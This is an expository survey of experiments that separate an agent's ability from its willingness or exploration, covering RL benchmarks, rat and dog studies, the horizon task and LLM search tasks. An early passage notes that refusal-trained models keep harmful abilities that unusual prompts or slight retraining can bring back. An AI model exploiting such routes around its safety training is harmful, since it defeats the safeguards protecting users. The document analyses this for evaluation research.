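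They suggest a behavioural test for whether an output was directed at a task. The output should change when a detail that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when any other detail does. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for "23 + 34". The model's answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so the model was not adding. A model that was adding would answer 58 after that change, and would still answer 57 if the user had written "23 plus 34".

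An evaluator can use this test to discard outputs that were not attempts. If a model attempts 40 of 100 problems and solves 36, its success rate is 36% overall but 90% among its attempts. The 90% figure is the better estimate of what the model can do when it tries, but Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on such a figure when the model attempts very few problems. A model that could solve only 22% of problems would still get both problems right about 5% of the time if it attempted only two. The 90% figure may also be too high if the model attempts mainly the easy problems, so an evaluator should check whether the problems it skipped were harder.

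This plausibly explains what happens when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. The training makes the model attempt such tasks less often, but usually doesn't change how often its attempts succeed. Unusual prompts or a little further training can often bring the behaviour back, which would be hard to explain if the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin regard a retrained model as a different model, but they accept that when very little training produces a behaviour, that is indirect evidence that the original model was already capable of it.

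Lehrer's problem comes back if the training works perfectly. Suppose a model would never attempt to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. The model might still succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin can avoid this result with an amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that the agent have a practically available action that would lead to success. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The ability then becomes a matter of degree, and a model that writes hate speech once in a million responses has kept a little of it.

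## Experiments that separate exploring from learning in trained agents

When a trained agent fails to reach a state in a test, its training record may show why. If it never reached that state in training, it had no chance to learn the way there, so the first thing to check is how it explored. If it got there many times and still can't do it reliably, how it learned is the first thing to check. The final score doesn't distinguish these cases, so experimenters have designed tasks and measurements that do.

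### Deep Sea

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes Deep Sea, a task whose only difficulty is exploration. A diver starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. Each move takes her down one row and either left or right. She chooses the direction by pressing one of two buttons, but the button that moves her right varies from cell to cell. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, and she considers these equally likely. The contents stay the same in every episode. To open the chest she must move right every time, and each move right reduces her total reward by 0.01/N.

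A diver who presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode, as at the two-button lock. With N = 50, she needs about 10¹⁵ episodes on average. A diver who assumes that the chest holds treasure until she learns otherwise moves right whenever she knows how. She learns the buttons in at least one more cell on the way in each episode, so she needs only about 26 episodes on average. A diver who makes a new guess about the contents before each episode, according to the odds, and acts on it takes about twice as long, because half her guesses are "bomb" and keep her away from the chest.

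Some agents almost certainly never open the chest, however many episodes they get. An agent that considers only the current episode values the unopened chest at 0, since treasure and bomb are equally likely, so it won't give up 0.01 of reward to get there. If it knew the way and considered one more episode, it would go, because it would expect to lose 0.01 in the first episode and gain 0.495 in the second. An agent that also values information, but only what its next move will reveal, fails too. Once it knows the buttons in the first cell, moving right from there reduces its reward and teaches it nothing immediately.

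In 2016 Osband and other researchers used a simpler task, a chain of N states with a tiny reward near the start and a large one at the far end. An agent that moves at random also needs exponentially many episodes to reach the large reward in this task. Tasks like these show how a method's learning time grows with distance, but their designers know in advance that exploration is the obstacle, which researchers would have to establish in a more complicated environment.

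### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. The player may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. DQN, the program that first learned to play many Atari games from the screen alone, scored 0. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that later programs without a special incentive to explore scored at most 2,500, even with up to 22 billion frames of play.

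In Pitfall!, a game with 32 treasures spread over 255 rooms, such programs never scored above zero. Many actions lose a few points, and the programs learned to stand still or pace near the start. They had never found anything that would make moving worthwhile, though an observer could easily have taken their behavior for a preference, and in a sense it was one.

The usual remedy was to pay the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This raised the best average score on Montezuma's Revenge to about 11,500 but left Pitfall! at zero. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two explanations. In "detachment", an agent explores half of one maze, drifts into another and uses up the bonuses there. By then it has forgotten how to return to where it stopped in the first maze, and no bonuses remain along the way to guide it back. In "derailment", the agent knows a route to a promising state but mixes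 in random actions to explore. If 5% of its actions go wrong, it completes an exact route of 100 steps only 0.6% of the time.

Their program, Go-Explore, avoids both problems:

1. It shrinks each screen image to a small, coarse grey picture and treats all screens with the same picture as one "cell". It keeps an archive of the cells it has visited and the best route to each.
2. It picks a cell from the archive, preferring those it has seldom visited or that recently led to new ones, and returns there by restoring a saved state of the game.
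3. From there it takes up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one, and adds any new cells to the archive.
4. When the search is over, a neural network learns to play from the best routes. It first practises from near the end of a route, then from earlier and earlier points, while the game adds random disturbances.

The search itself uses no neural network. In the 2019 version it solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs, and the trained networks averaged 43,763 points.

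Those experiments also show that an agent can reach a state without learning to return to it. When a network practised on a single route that solved the first level, training succeeded only 40% of the time. When it practised on ten routes at once, all five attempts succeeded. The search had already reached the same states in both cases.

### What restoring a saved state assumes

Restoring a saved state requires a simulator that can return to any earlier moment, which isn't possible with a robot in a real kitchen. Go-Explore's search also ran on a version of the game without random disturbances, so the same actions always had the same results.

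Restoring a saved state helps the search more than the reset action in earlier sections, which only returns the agent to the start. The program can go back to just before a mistake, so traps do not harm the search. Restoring can also preserve a lucky outcome. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that no series of actions in poker reliably gives a player two aces. A search that restored saved states could save the moment when the aces arrived and continue from there, reaching states that no player can bring about at will. Training the network under random disturbances is therefore an important check, because a route that depended on luck would tend to fail.

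In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues later tested a version that returns to a cell by playing its way there. It averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall!, so the method doesn't depend on restoring states. However, the researchers defined this version's cells by features they chose for each game, such as the room number and the explorer's position. Scores were far higher when the method used the same kind of features but restored states.

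*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes GowU, a program that restores saved states but doesn't use Go-Explore's coarse pictures. GowU plays many copies of the game at once with mostly random moves. When a copy loses a life, GowU replaces it with a duplicate of the copy that has the highest score, breaking ties in favor of the one in the least familiar state. The researchers kept random disturbances on throughout but switched off Pitfall!'s timer during the search.

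Every program in the table was tested with "sticky actions", meaning the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

| Player | Restores saved states | Features chosen for the game | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best program before Go-Explore | No | No | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
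| Go-Explore, 2020 | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| GowU, 2026 | Yes | No | 196,312 | 101,972 |

GowU's search found routes that scored 98,249 points on average in Montezuma's Revenge, and the networks trained on such routes scored twice as much. But this training used far more frames than the search did. Mhammedi and Cohan conclude that exploration had become the easier part, although researchers had long treated the game as a test of exploration.

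Progress without restored states has been slower. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes an exploration bonus that ignores random noise. With this bonus, an agent began to score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for an older bonus. Lintunen and Machado (2026) introduced a program called Wayfarer in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. It learns from a single copy of the game, teaching itself longer manoeuvres, such as crossing a room, while learning when to use them. On ten especially hard Atari games, it outperformed every other program that learns this way, with a median score of 69% of the human level.

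Neither Wayfarer nor any program it was compared with scored above zero on Pitfall!. Yet a fifth of the way through training, Wayfarer could cross a deadly puddle, climb out of holes and travel underground, none of which was apparent from its score.

### Comparing the best experience with the learned policy

GowU searches first and trains a network afterwards, so the resources each stage uses are easy to measure separately. Most agents explore and learn at the same time. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes a measure for these agents that compares the best episodes an agent produced during training with what its learned policy usually achieves.

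The "best experience" can be the average score of the top 5% of all episodes so far, or of the top 5% of recent episodes that the agent still has in memory. If the environment has no randomness, it can simply be the best single episode, because repeating the same actions would give the same score again. To combine results from different games, Berseth calculates

gap = (best experience − learned policy) / (best experience − starting policy)

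If the best episodes average 300 points, the learned policy averages 100 and the starting policy scores 0, the gap is 0.67. A large gap suggests that the agent found good behaviour but failed to learn it. When the gap is small, the agent seems to have learned about as much as its experience allowed, so it would need to explore better to improve.

A small gap suggests that exploration is the problem only if there is some reason, such as a human record, to think a higher score is possible. The gap can also be small because the agent already does about as well as anyone can. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task that standard methods handle well, the gap was small and the score was high.

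The experiments used two common algorithms, DQN and PPO. DQN estimates the value of each action and learns from stored experience, while PPO adjusts its policy directly using fresh experience. The environments included simulated walking and running, several Atari games, simplified Atari games, and Craftax, a survival game. Berseth ran every experiment with four random seeds.

Overall, the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy. On five games that represent Atari as a whole, both algorithms' learned policies scored only a little over 30% of what their best experience scored. The result for recent episodes was similar, so the agents were failing to match good play that was still available to learn from. On Montezuma's Revenge, the learned policy usually scored close to zero, even though training had produced many much better episodes. In many cases, further training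 did not shrink the gap.

Two changes should have helped but made the gap larger. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised the agent's scores, but it raised the score of its best experience by more. Larger networks also had larger gaps. On HalfCheetah, a network with one layer had almost no gap, and the gap grew as Berseth added layers.

The measure can also rank algorithms in a different order than their scores do. On the five Atari games, DQN scored higher than PPO but made poorer use of its recent experience. PPO would probably gain more from better exploration, and DQN from better learning.

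### Lucky episodes

The main weakness of this measure is that the best 5% of episodes include the luckiest. Suppose an agent has finished learning and its scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. The top 5% of its episodes will average about 203, roughly twice its overall average. That gap is within the range that Berseth found, but here it comes from luck rather than a failure to learn.

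Berseth addresses this with environments that have no randomness of their own. The best single episode is certainly repeatable in these environments, yet the learned policies still fell well short of it. Luck in the environment therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the agent may still have been lucky in its own random actions. DQN takes some actions at random to explore, and in a simplified version of Breakout these often disrupted good play. When it stopped taking them, its score came close to the top 5%. So much of the gap in that game came from DQN's random actions, and the learned policy was better than its average score suggested. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, PPO did poorly even without random actions.

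An evaluator with a simulator could measure luck more directly by replaying the actions from each of the best episodes many times with the disturbances on. If the average stays high, the episode didn't depend on luck. A low average is harder to interpret, because a fixed list of actions can't respond to disturbances the way a good policy can.

Another way to separate exploring from learning is to assign them to different agents. In *LatentGym* (2026), a set of related tasks with a hidden common structure, one agent plays the early tasks, and a second agent inherits the full record and plays the rest. Changing only the first agent measures exploration, while changing only the second measures how well an agent uses the record. In the second comparison, the agents work from the same record, so a lucky start helps them equally. Language models can also fail for reasons other than too little exploration,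 which did not explain their wrong diagnoses across 420 sessions in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026).

### Seeking a feature and avoiding it

Sometimes an agent fails to bring something about because nothing it does makes any difference. Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals*, test for this by asking how much it matters whether the agent wants the thing. They start with a long list of "proto-goals", which are features of the environment that are either present or absent, such as "the taxi is in this square". For each one they estimate two values from the agent's past experience. V_seek is the value of the situation to an agent that earns 1 when the feature occurs, and V_avoid is its value to an agent that loses 1 when it occurs. The feature counts as uncontrollable if

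average V_seek − average (−V_avoid) < τ

where τ is a small threshold (0.1 in their larger experiments). The two averages are roughly how often the feature occurs when the agent seeks it and when the agent avoids it, with later occurrences counting for less.

In the previous section's example, two buttons each light a different lamp but light the wrong one 10% of the time. With one press, an agent seeking the left lamp lights it 90% of the time, and an agent avoiding it lights it 10% of the time. The difference is 0.8, so the lamp is controllable. If the wrong lamp came on half the time, the difference would be zero.

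Bagaria and colleagues checked the test on three kinds of feature that an agent can observe but not influence:

- In a game where a taxi collects a passenger, the passenger's destination stays the same throughout an episode.
- On a four-by-four grid, a timer counts from 1 to 100 whatever the agent does. It will show 50 at some point if the episode lasts long enough, so a simple record of visited states would suggest that the agent can make it show 50.
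- In a visual grid, one layer of the image shows the player, and two more layers contain distracting pixels that light up at random.

They let an agent act at random, applied the test to the resulting data and compared its results with the right answers. The test classified the features correctly, and its accuracy depended on how much data it had.

Timers still cause problems for newer programs. Wayfarer looks for slow changes in its observations, because these often mean that it has reached somewhere new, but a countdown also changes slowly. Lintunen and Machado therefore train the part of the program that looks for such changes to infer which action the agent took from two observations some steps apart. A countdown doesn't help with this, so the program is less likely to represent it. Wayfarer performed better with this training than without it.

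The seek-and-avoid test provides little information about states an agent has never visited. Bagaria and colleagues discard any feature the agent has never encountered before considering whether it is controllable. That is sensible for choosing practice goals, but it would exclude the chest in Deep Sea until the agent had reached it. The estimates also depend on the data. If influencing a feature takes a long series of precise actions and the data contain only clumsy attempts, seeking and avoiding may look equally ineffective.

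### Changing the method or the budget

An experiment that traces a failure to exploration or to learning does so for only one training method, and another method often succeeds with the same body and actions. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put an object on a chosen shelf, with a reward only if it succeeded. Go-Explore's search found ways to reach all four shelves, and policies trained on its routes succeeded in 99% of trials. A method with a bonus for new states had 50 times as much practice as that search but never learned to grasp the object reliably. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. Since the arm was capable of the task, PPO failed because it did not find the reward.

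More training can also reverse the result. Bagaria and colleagues compared their agent with Agent57, a strong Atari program, on a puzzle from the game Baba Is You, in which players change the rules by pushing words around. Agent57 made no progress in 200 million frames with any of the settings they tried, but it could solve the puzzle with a billion frames.

If every known method fails, the case for inability is stronger, but it can still be weak. In the game Pitfall!, programs tested with sticky actions had scored no points until Go-Explore passed the human average. Proving that no agent of a given design could reach a state requires an argument that covers every policy the design allows, like the proof that three memory states are too few to visit all the corners of a cube. A large neural network allows too many policies to check one by one, and only a tiny fraction of them come up in training.

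## Experiments on exploration in animals and people

Psychologists can't list every policy open to a rat or a person either, but they can keep the subject the same and change what it stands to gain or what it has learned to expect. If a rat makes many errors in a maze one day and almost none the next, and the only change is that it found food at the end, the earlier errors didn't show that it was unable to run the maze well.

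### Latent learning

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, another from the third, and another only from the seventh. On the seventh day, the last group was still entering as many dead ends as on the first. After its first meal in the maze, it almost immediately made as few errors as the rats that had found food from the start.

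Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran a similar experiment in 1930. One group of rats found food every day, a second never found any, and a third found it only from the eleventh day. As Ormrod (2008) recounts in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, the second and third groups made somewhat fewer wrong turns over time even without food. Once the third group began to find food, its errors fell below those of the first group.

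Blodgett called this latent learning, meaning learning that does not show in performance. The rats fed from the first day are an essential comparison. If the late-fed rats had only begun to learn when the food appeared, they would have needed about as many days to improve as the first group. They improved much faster, so they must already have learned something useful while they seemed to be wandering.

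### The dispute over what the rats learned

Tolman concluded that the rats had built a "cognitive map" of the maze, and that reward has more effect on whether an animal uses what it knows than on whether it learns. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to their claim that the experiments prove learning needs no reward. The unfed rats may have had another reward. *Tell me why*, a 2024 article on memory, attributes their slight improvement to the small reward of getting out of the maze.

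The effect also depends on the type of experiment. Philip Jensen's *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957) describes a literature of more than a hundred studies. Rats that had explored a maze before finding food in it generally made fewer errors than rats new to the maze. Results were contradictory when experimenters changed what the rats wanted, for example by letting thirsty rats pass food and then testing them when they were hungry. So an animal that passed a place while looking for something else may or may not know how to get back there.

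Philip Jensen tested whether rats learn a map of a maze or just grow tired of its dead ends. In his first experiment, rats explored a maze with dead ends for six hours over two days, and later found food there more efficiently than rats that had explored only a smaller maze. In the second, the rats explored only the correct path, with the dead ends blocked off, and in the third, the maze had neither dead ends nor a single correct path. Exploration gave no measurable advantage in either of these experiments. Jensen took this as evidence that rats don't learn a map, but the first two experiments used only 21 rats each, so the second could easily have missed a modest benefit.

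Later work suggests that what a rat gains depends on how it explores. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, describe an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored until they reached the empty place where food would later be. Others explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. Both groups later learned faster than rats that had not explored, and the first group learned fastest. In an experiment by Sutherland and Linggard, rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had first practised with the platform in a different place initially took longer to find it than rats with no practice, but became faster than them after learning the new location.

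Evidence for a more elaborate map is weaker. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues blocked the route rats had learned and offered them 18 others, and the rats most often chose one that led towards the food. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the results of similar experiments and found that they replicate poorly and offer little evidence that rats take shortcuts. This weakens the case that rats can plan routes they have never taken, but latent learning does not require that ability.

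The dispute is mostly about what learning requires and what form the knowledge takes. The rats' errors on the tenth day made them look less capable than they were, whether they had a map of the maze or a dislike of dead ends.

### Learned helplessness

Tolman and Honzik's rats showed what they had learned once there was food to gain, but in another experiment, animals with a powerful incentive to escape still did not. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. They strapped the first group into a harness and gave them 64 electric shocks, each of which a dog could end by pressing a panel with its head. The second group's shocks matched the first group's average duration on each trial, but pressing the panel did nothing. In this "yoked" design, both groups received about the same amount of shock, but only the first had any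 control over it. The third group received no shocks in the harness.

The next day, or on the first day for the untreated dogs, the experimenters put each dog in a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began. The dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping the barrier. If it did not jump, the shock lasted 50 seconds. Each dog had ten trials.

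| Group | Experience in the harness | Dogs that failed to escape in at least 9 of 10 trials | Average failures in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Could end each shock | 0 of 8 | 2.63 |
| Yoked | Could not end the shocks | 6 of 8 (75%) | 7.25 |
| Untreated | No harness session | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 2.25 |

A week later, the experimenters tested the six yoked dogs that had failed so often again, and five of them failed on every trial.

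The groups were small, and the experimenters had excluded two dogs from the escape group for not learning to press the panel. This might have left that group with unusually quick learners. But one of the excluded dogs later escaped from the box normally, and the other was too ill to test.

In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier let dogs escape shocks in the box before giving them inescapable shocks in the harness. In the harness, these dogs kept pressing the useless panels more than dogs without that earlier success, and they could still escape from the box afterwards. Earlier time in the box did not help dogs that had been unable to end the shocks there, so the protection apparently came from the experience of control.

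Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did would end a shock. This belief gave them less reason to try and made it harder for them to learn from success. Some dogs occasionally jumped the barrier, ended the shock, and then went back to enduring shocks.

### From learned helplessness to learned control

Half a century later, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed much of their own account in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. They concluded that passivity is the default response to a long unpleasant experience, not something animals learn, and that to overcome it, an animal has to learn that it has control.

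*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes experiments in which some rats could turn a wheel to end shocks to the tail, while yoked partners received identical shocks but could not end them. Inescapable shocks strongly activated cells that release serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. Blocking this activity prevented the later changes in behaviour, and inducing it with drugs produced the same changes without any shock. When a rat can end the shocks, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect this and dampen the response in the brainstem.

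This account fits the duration of the effect of inescapable shock better than the original theory does. The effect usually lasts only two or three days, which is surprisingly short for a learned belief but about as long as the sensitised cells take to recover. The dogs that still failed after a week had also failed in the box the day after the harness, and Seligman and Maier suggested at the time that the box itself might have come to trigger the state.

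### Whether the dogs chose to stay

The other side of the barrier was a reachable state, and the dogs were physically able to get there. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) reduced the failure to escape by repeatedly forcing dogs to make the movement that ended the shock. Stronger shocks in the box did not remove the effect, so an evaluator who relied on incentives alone would have wrongly concluded that the dogs could not escape.

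Under the original theory, a dog's staying put could count as a choice based on a false belief. If the dog is sure that jumping is useless, it has no reason to jump, just as an ideal agent with a dogmatic prior has no reason to depart from its policy. But the theory also included a learning deficit, and a dog that cannot learn from a successful jump is not simply acting on its beliefs.

The revised theory makes the failure to escape look more like an inability. Blocking the serotonin cells during the later test removes the effects of inescapable shock, even though it gives the rat no new information about how to escape. This evidence is not conclusive, because ordinary choices also depend on brain activity. The dogs somewhat resemble Lehrer's man with his aversion to red sweets. The dogs could make the movement but, for a time, could not reliably start it or learn from its success. It would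 therefore be misleading to say either that they chose not to jump or that they could not jump.

The result also depends on the test. In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), even rats with no earlier shocks failed when they had to jump up to escape one. When rats had to press a bar instead, earlier inescapable shocks interfered with escape if it took three presses, but not if it took one or two. A task that all rats fail or all rats manage can't reveal an effect of the earlier shocks, which is why an experimenter needs a control group that can do the task.

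### The horizon task

In studies of people, experimenters can change the value of exploring by changing only how many choices remain. Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the horizon task for this purpose in 2014. A player chooses between two slot machines with different average payouts, and each machine's payouts vary around its average with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenter dictates the first four choices in each game, and the player then makes either one or six free choices.

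The comparison uses the first free choice. At that point the player has seen the same amount of evidence in both kinds of game, so only the number of remaining choices differs. For example, suppose a player knows that one machine averages 50 points, and the other paid 47 the only time she tried it. With one free choice, trying the second machine again costs her 3 points on average and brings no later benefit. With six, there is about a 30% chance that the result will make the second machine look better. If she then stays with whichever looks better, the information is worth about 5.3 points over the last five choices, so it pays to try. (This assumes she had no earlier expectations about the second machine.)

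The task measures directed and random exploration separately, as *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random* explains:

- To measure directed exploration, the experimenter shows the player one result from one machine and three from the other, then counts how much more often she picks the less familiar machine when she has six choices left instead of one.
- To measure random exploration, the experimenter shows the player two results from each machine, then counts how much more often she picks the one with the lower average when more choices remain.

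Wilson and colleagues found that people increase both kinds of exploration when they have more choices left. The games with one free choice provide a baseline for each person. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out, this controls for a general liking or dislike of uncertainty. Without this baseline, someone who always avoids unfamiliar machines would look the same as someone who avoids them only when there is nothing to gain from learning.

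Other researchers have since used the task many times. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reported in 2020 that people who discount future rewards more steeply do less directed exploration, as the theory of patience would predict. In *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, published in 2025, each participant played 128 test games, and random exploration was lower in older adults. Neither study exactly replicates the original, but both could detect differences between people because the number of remaining choices affects how people explore.

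A person who explores only in the longer games was evidently able to explore in the shorter ones. If she behaves the same way in both, she may be impatient, or she may not have worked out that information is worth more in a longer game. The cause need not be a preference. In the experiment on the frontopolar cortex, a region at the front of the brain, magnetic stimulation reduced directed exploration but not random exploration, even though the games and payments were the same.

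### The same designs with artificial agents

Experimenters can use all three designs on artificial agents, often with better controls. Seligman and Maier had to compare different dogs, because no dog could both have the harness session and go without it. With a program, experimenters can make two identical copies and give each a different treatment.

Menezes and colleagues ran the latent-learning design on simulated agents. Each agent explored a maze for 50 trials without reward, followed by 50 trials with a reward of 5 at the goal. It learned a quantity M(s, s′, a), which is how often it expects to visit place s′ after taking action a in place s, with later visits counting for less. It then valued each action as

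Q(s, a) = sum over places s′ of M(s, s′, a) · R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward at s′. Suppose that, for the goal, M is 0.8 if the agent turns left and 0.3 if it turns right. Without a reward, both turns are worth 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Once it learns that the goal pays 5, they are worth 4 and 1.5, so it turns left. Agents that had explored in this way learned to reach the goal faster than agents that had not. As with the rats, exploration helped most when it ended at the place where the reward would later be.

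Many artificial agents do not learn this way. DQN, for example, learns the value of each action directly from reward. If the maze contains no reward, these values tend towards zero wherever the agent has been, so it has to learn the route after the reward appears. Before then, it might wander just as an agent that learns without reward does, but only that other agent would already know most of what it needed to run the maze.

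The mechanism behind learned helplessness does not carry over to artificial agents either. They have no dorsal raphe nucleus, and their passivity may have a different cause in their learning rule. A simple learner that takes 10% of its actions at random would still try to jump the barrier occasionally, and each success would raise its estimate of jumping's value. In the horizon task, an agent that is not told how many choices remain cannot adjust its first free choice to that number. It would behave the same way in both kinds of game, but this would not show how much it values information.

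## Experiments on how well language models explore

Experimenters can tell a language model its goal and budget in words, which they can't do with a rat. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that turns that text into actions and returns the results. If such an agent explores too little, the cause may be the model, the harness or the instructions.

### Three searches with decoys

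In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed three tasks in which a mediocre solution is easy to find and a much better one takes more searching. The model has a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best value it finds divided by the best possible value.

- In HillSearch, the model names a number from 0 to 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. Seven low hills, with peaks of at most 5, serve as decoys. One very narrow hill reaches 20.
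- In TreeSearch, the model sees a map of 772 nodes but not their values. It can query any node next to one it has already queried. The root leads to six gateways, and each gateway opens onto five chains. Three gateways are decoys. They start at 2, but their chains soon almost stop rising and end at about 16 after some 40 nodes. The good gateways start at only 1, but their chains gain 4 at every step and reach 45 at the twelfth node.
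- In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition, which requires four particular variables to have the right values. The other 40 don't involve those four variables, so they give no clue about them. A model that satisfies only these 40 scores 0.33.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program for each task. The one for HillSearch spends 80% of its queries on random points spread evenly over the range and the rest near the best point so far. The one for TreeSearch picks an available node at random, favouring nodes whose parents had high values. The one for MaxSatSearch tries random settings for half its budget, then changes one variable at a time in the best of them. With 48 queries, the average scores were:

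| Searcher | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Newer models have since superseded all of these. GPT-5 also ran at its minimal reasoning setting, which keeps it from reasoning at length before it answers, so its scores may understate its ability. However, more reasoning did not reliably improve scores, as GPT-5-mini did worse on all three tasks at the medium setting.

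The researchers looked most closely at Qwen2.5-7B. In HillSearch, it tried different regions for fewer than ten queries and then stayed around a low peak. In TreeSearch, it followed almost any branch it entered to the end, and in MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few variables at a time. Larger budgets helped Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-mini much less than they helped the simple programs.

A better search of the tree would have taken only 22 queries. An agent could use 12 to query all six gateways and one node beyond each, where the good branches are already at 5 and the decoys at 3, and then ten more to follow a good chain to its end.

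### Splitting one long run into several short ones

The models committed early to one region and used their remaining queries there. An ideal agent may leave states unexplored when the drawbacks of exploring outweigh the benefits, but the models didn't have this reason to explore less. They were told to find the maximum, and queries within the budget carried no penalty. They also couldn't save queries by stopping early, because every run lasted for the full number.

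JafariRaviz and colleagues tested whether this was a good use of the budget by splitting it. A model might get four runs of 12 queries instead of one run of 48, with only the best result counting. They proved that splitting cannot beat the best possible single run, because one run of 48 could make all the queries that the four short runs make. (In the tree, the four explored regions all contain the root, so together they are connected.) If splitting raises a model's score, the model was not using its single run as well as possible.

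Splitting raised most scores. With four runs, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 in TreeSearch, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.33 to 0.66 in HillSearch. But GPT-5's score fell from 0.78 to 0.76 in MaxSatSearch, and Qwen3-4B, which already scored 0.91 in TreeSearch, did not improve there.

The layout of the tree explains most of GPT-5's gain. Suppose an agent picks a gateway at random and follows one chain to the end. Half the time it finds 45, and half the time it uses up about 40 queries to find 16, so its average score is

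½ × 1 + ½ × 16/45 ≈ 0.68

If four such agents get 12 queries each, each has just enough to reach the end of a good chain, and there is a 15/16 chance that at least one picks a good gateway. Their average best score is about 0.95. Both figures are close to GPT-5's. Splitting the queries into too many runs helps less. With 36 queries in total, three runs of 12 raised GPT-5's score from 0.58 to 0.93, but four runs of nine raised it only to 0.65, because nine queries are too few to reach the end of any good chain.

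Splitting makes no difference to an agent that searches at random. If every query succeeds with the same independent chance r, all 48 fail with probability (1 − r)⁴⁸, however they are grouped. A gain from splitting therefore suggests that the later queries of a long run are less likely to succeed than the first queries of a fresh one. For example, if a model succeeds 20% of the time with 12 queries but only 30% of the time with 48, at least one of four separate 12-query runs will succeed 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time.

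So the models' early commitment was not the best choice for the goal in their instructions. This counts strongly against the idea that they had correctly judged more exploration to be pointless. It does not show that they could have acted differently within a single run, since a model cannot erase its history partway through.

This also doesn't show that the models reasoned badly from their beliefs. According to the TreeSearch instructions, neighbouring values differ by at most 4, so an optimistic agent might expect a chain of 40 nodes to reach 160 and try the long chains first. But a mistaken belief about trees wouldn't explain early commitment in the other two tasks.

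### Replacing the history with a summary

JafariRaviz and colleagues also tried to improve single runs by replacing Qwen2.5-7B's history with a summary at regular intervals. In HillSearch, the summary listed the points so far in order and identified the largest gaps between them. In TreeSearch, it listed the nodes available to query, and in MaxSatSearch, it listed the variables the model had rarely changed.

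The best versions raised the model's scores from 0.33 to 0.62, from 0.71 to 0.82 and from 0.45 to 0.66. All three improved scores are still below those of the simple programs. The researchers tested summaries only on this small model, so larger models may respond differently.

The summaries contained no new facts about the environment, so the model already had the information it needed to search better. But they included a statement that the model was taking over from an earlier agent and, for TreeSearch, a warning not to continue blindly along the last path. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these additions from the effect of a shorter history. Either way, the same model found better solutions with the same queries, so its ordinary score was not the limit of what it could do.

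### GPT-5 with a map

GPT-5 explored far better in another experiment. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) placed nine models in three mazes of 19 by 21 cells. Each model saw the five-by-five area around it and had 400 moves to reveal the whole maze. The harness kept the map, marking each unknown cell with a question mark.

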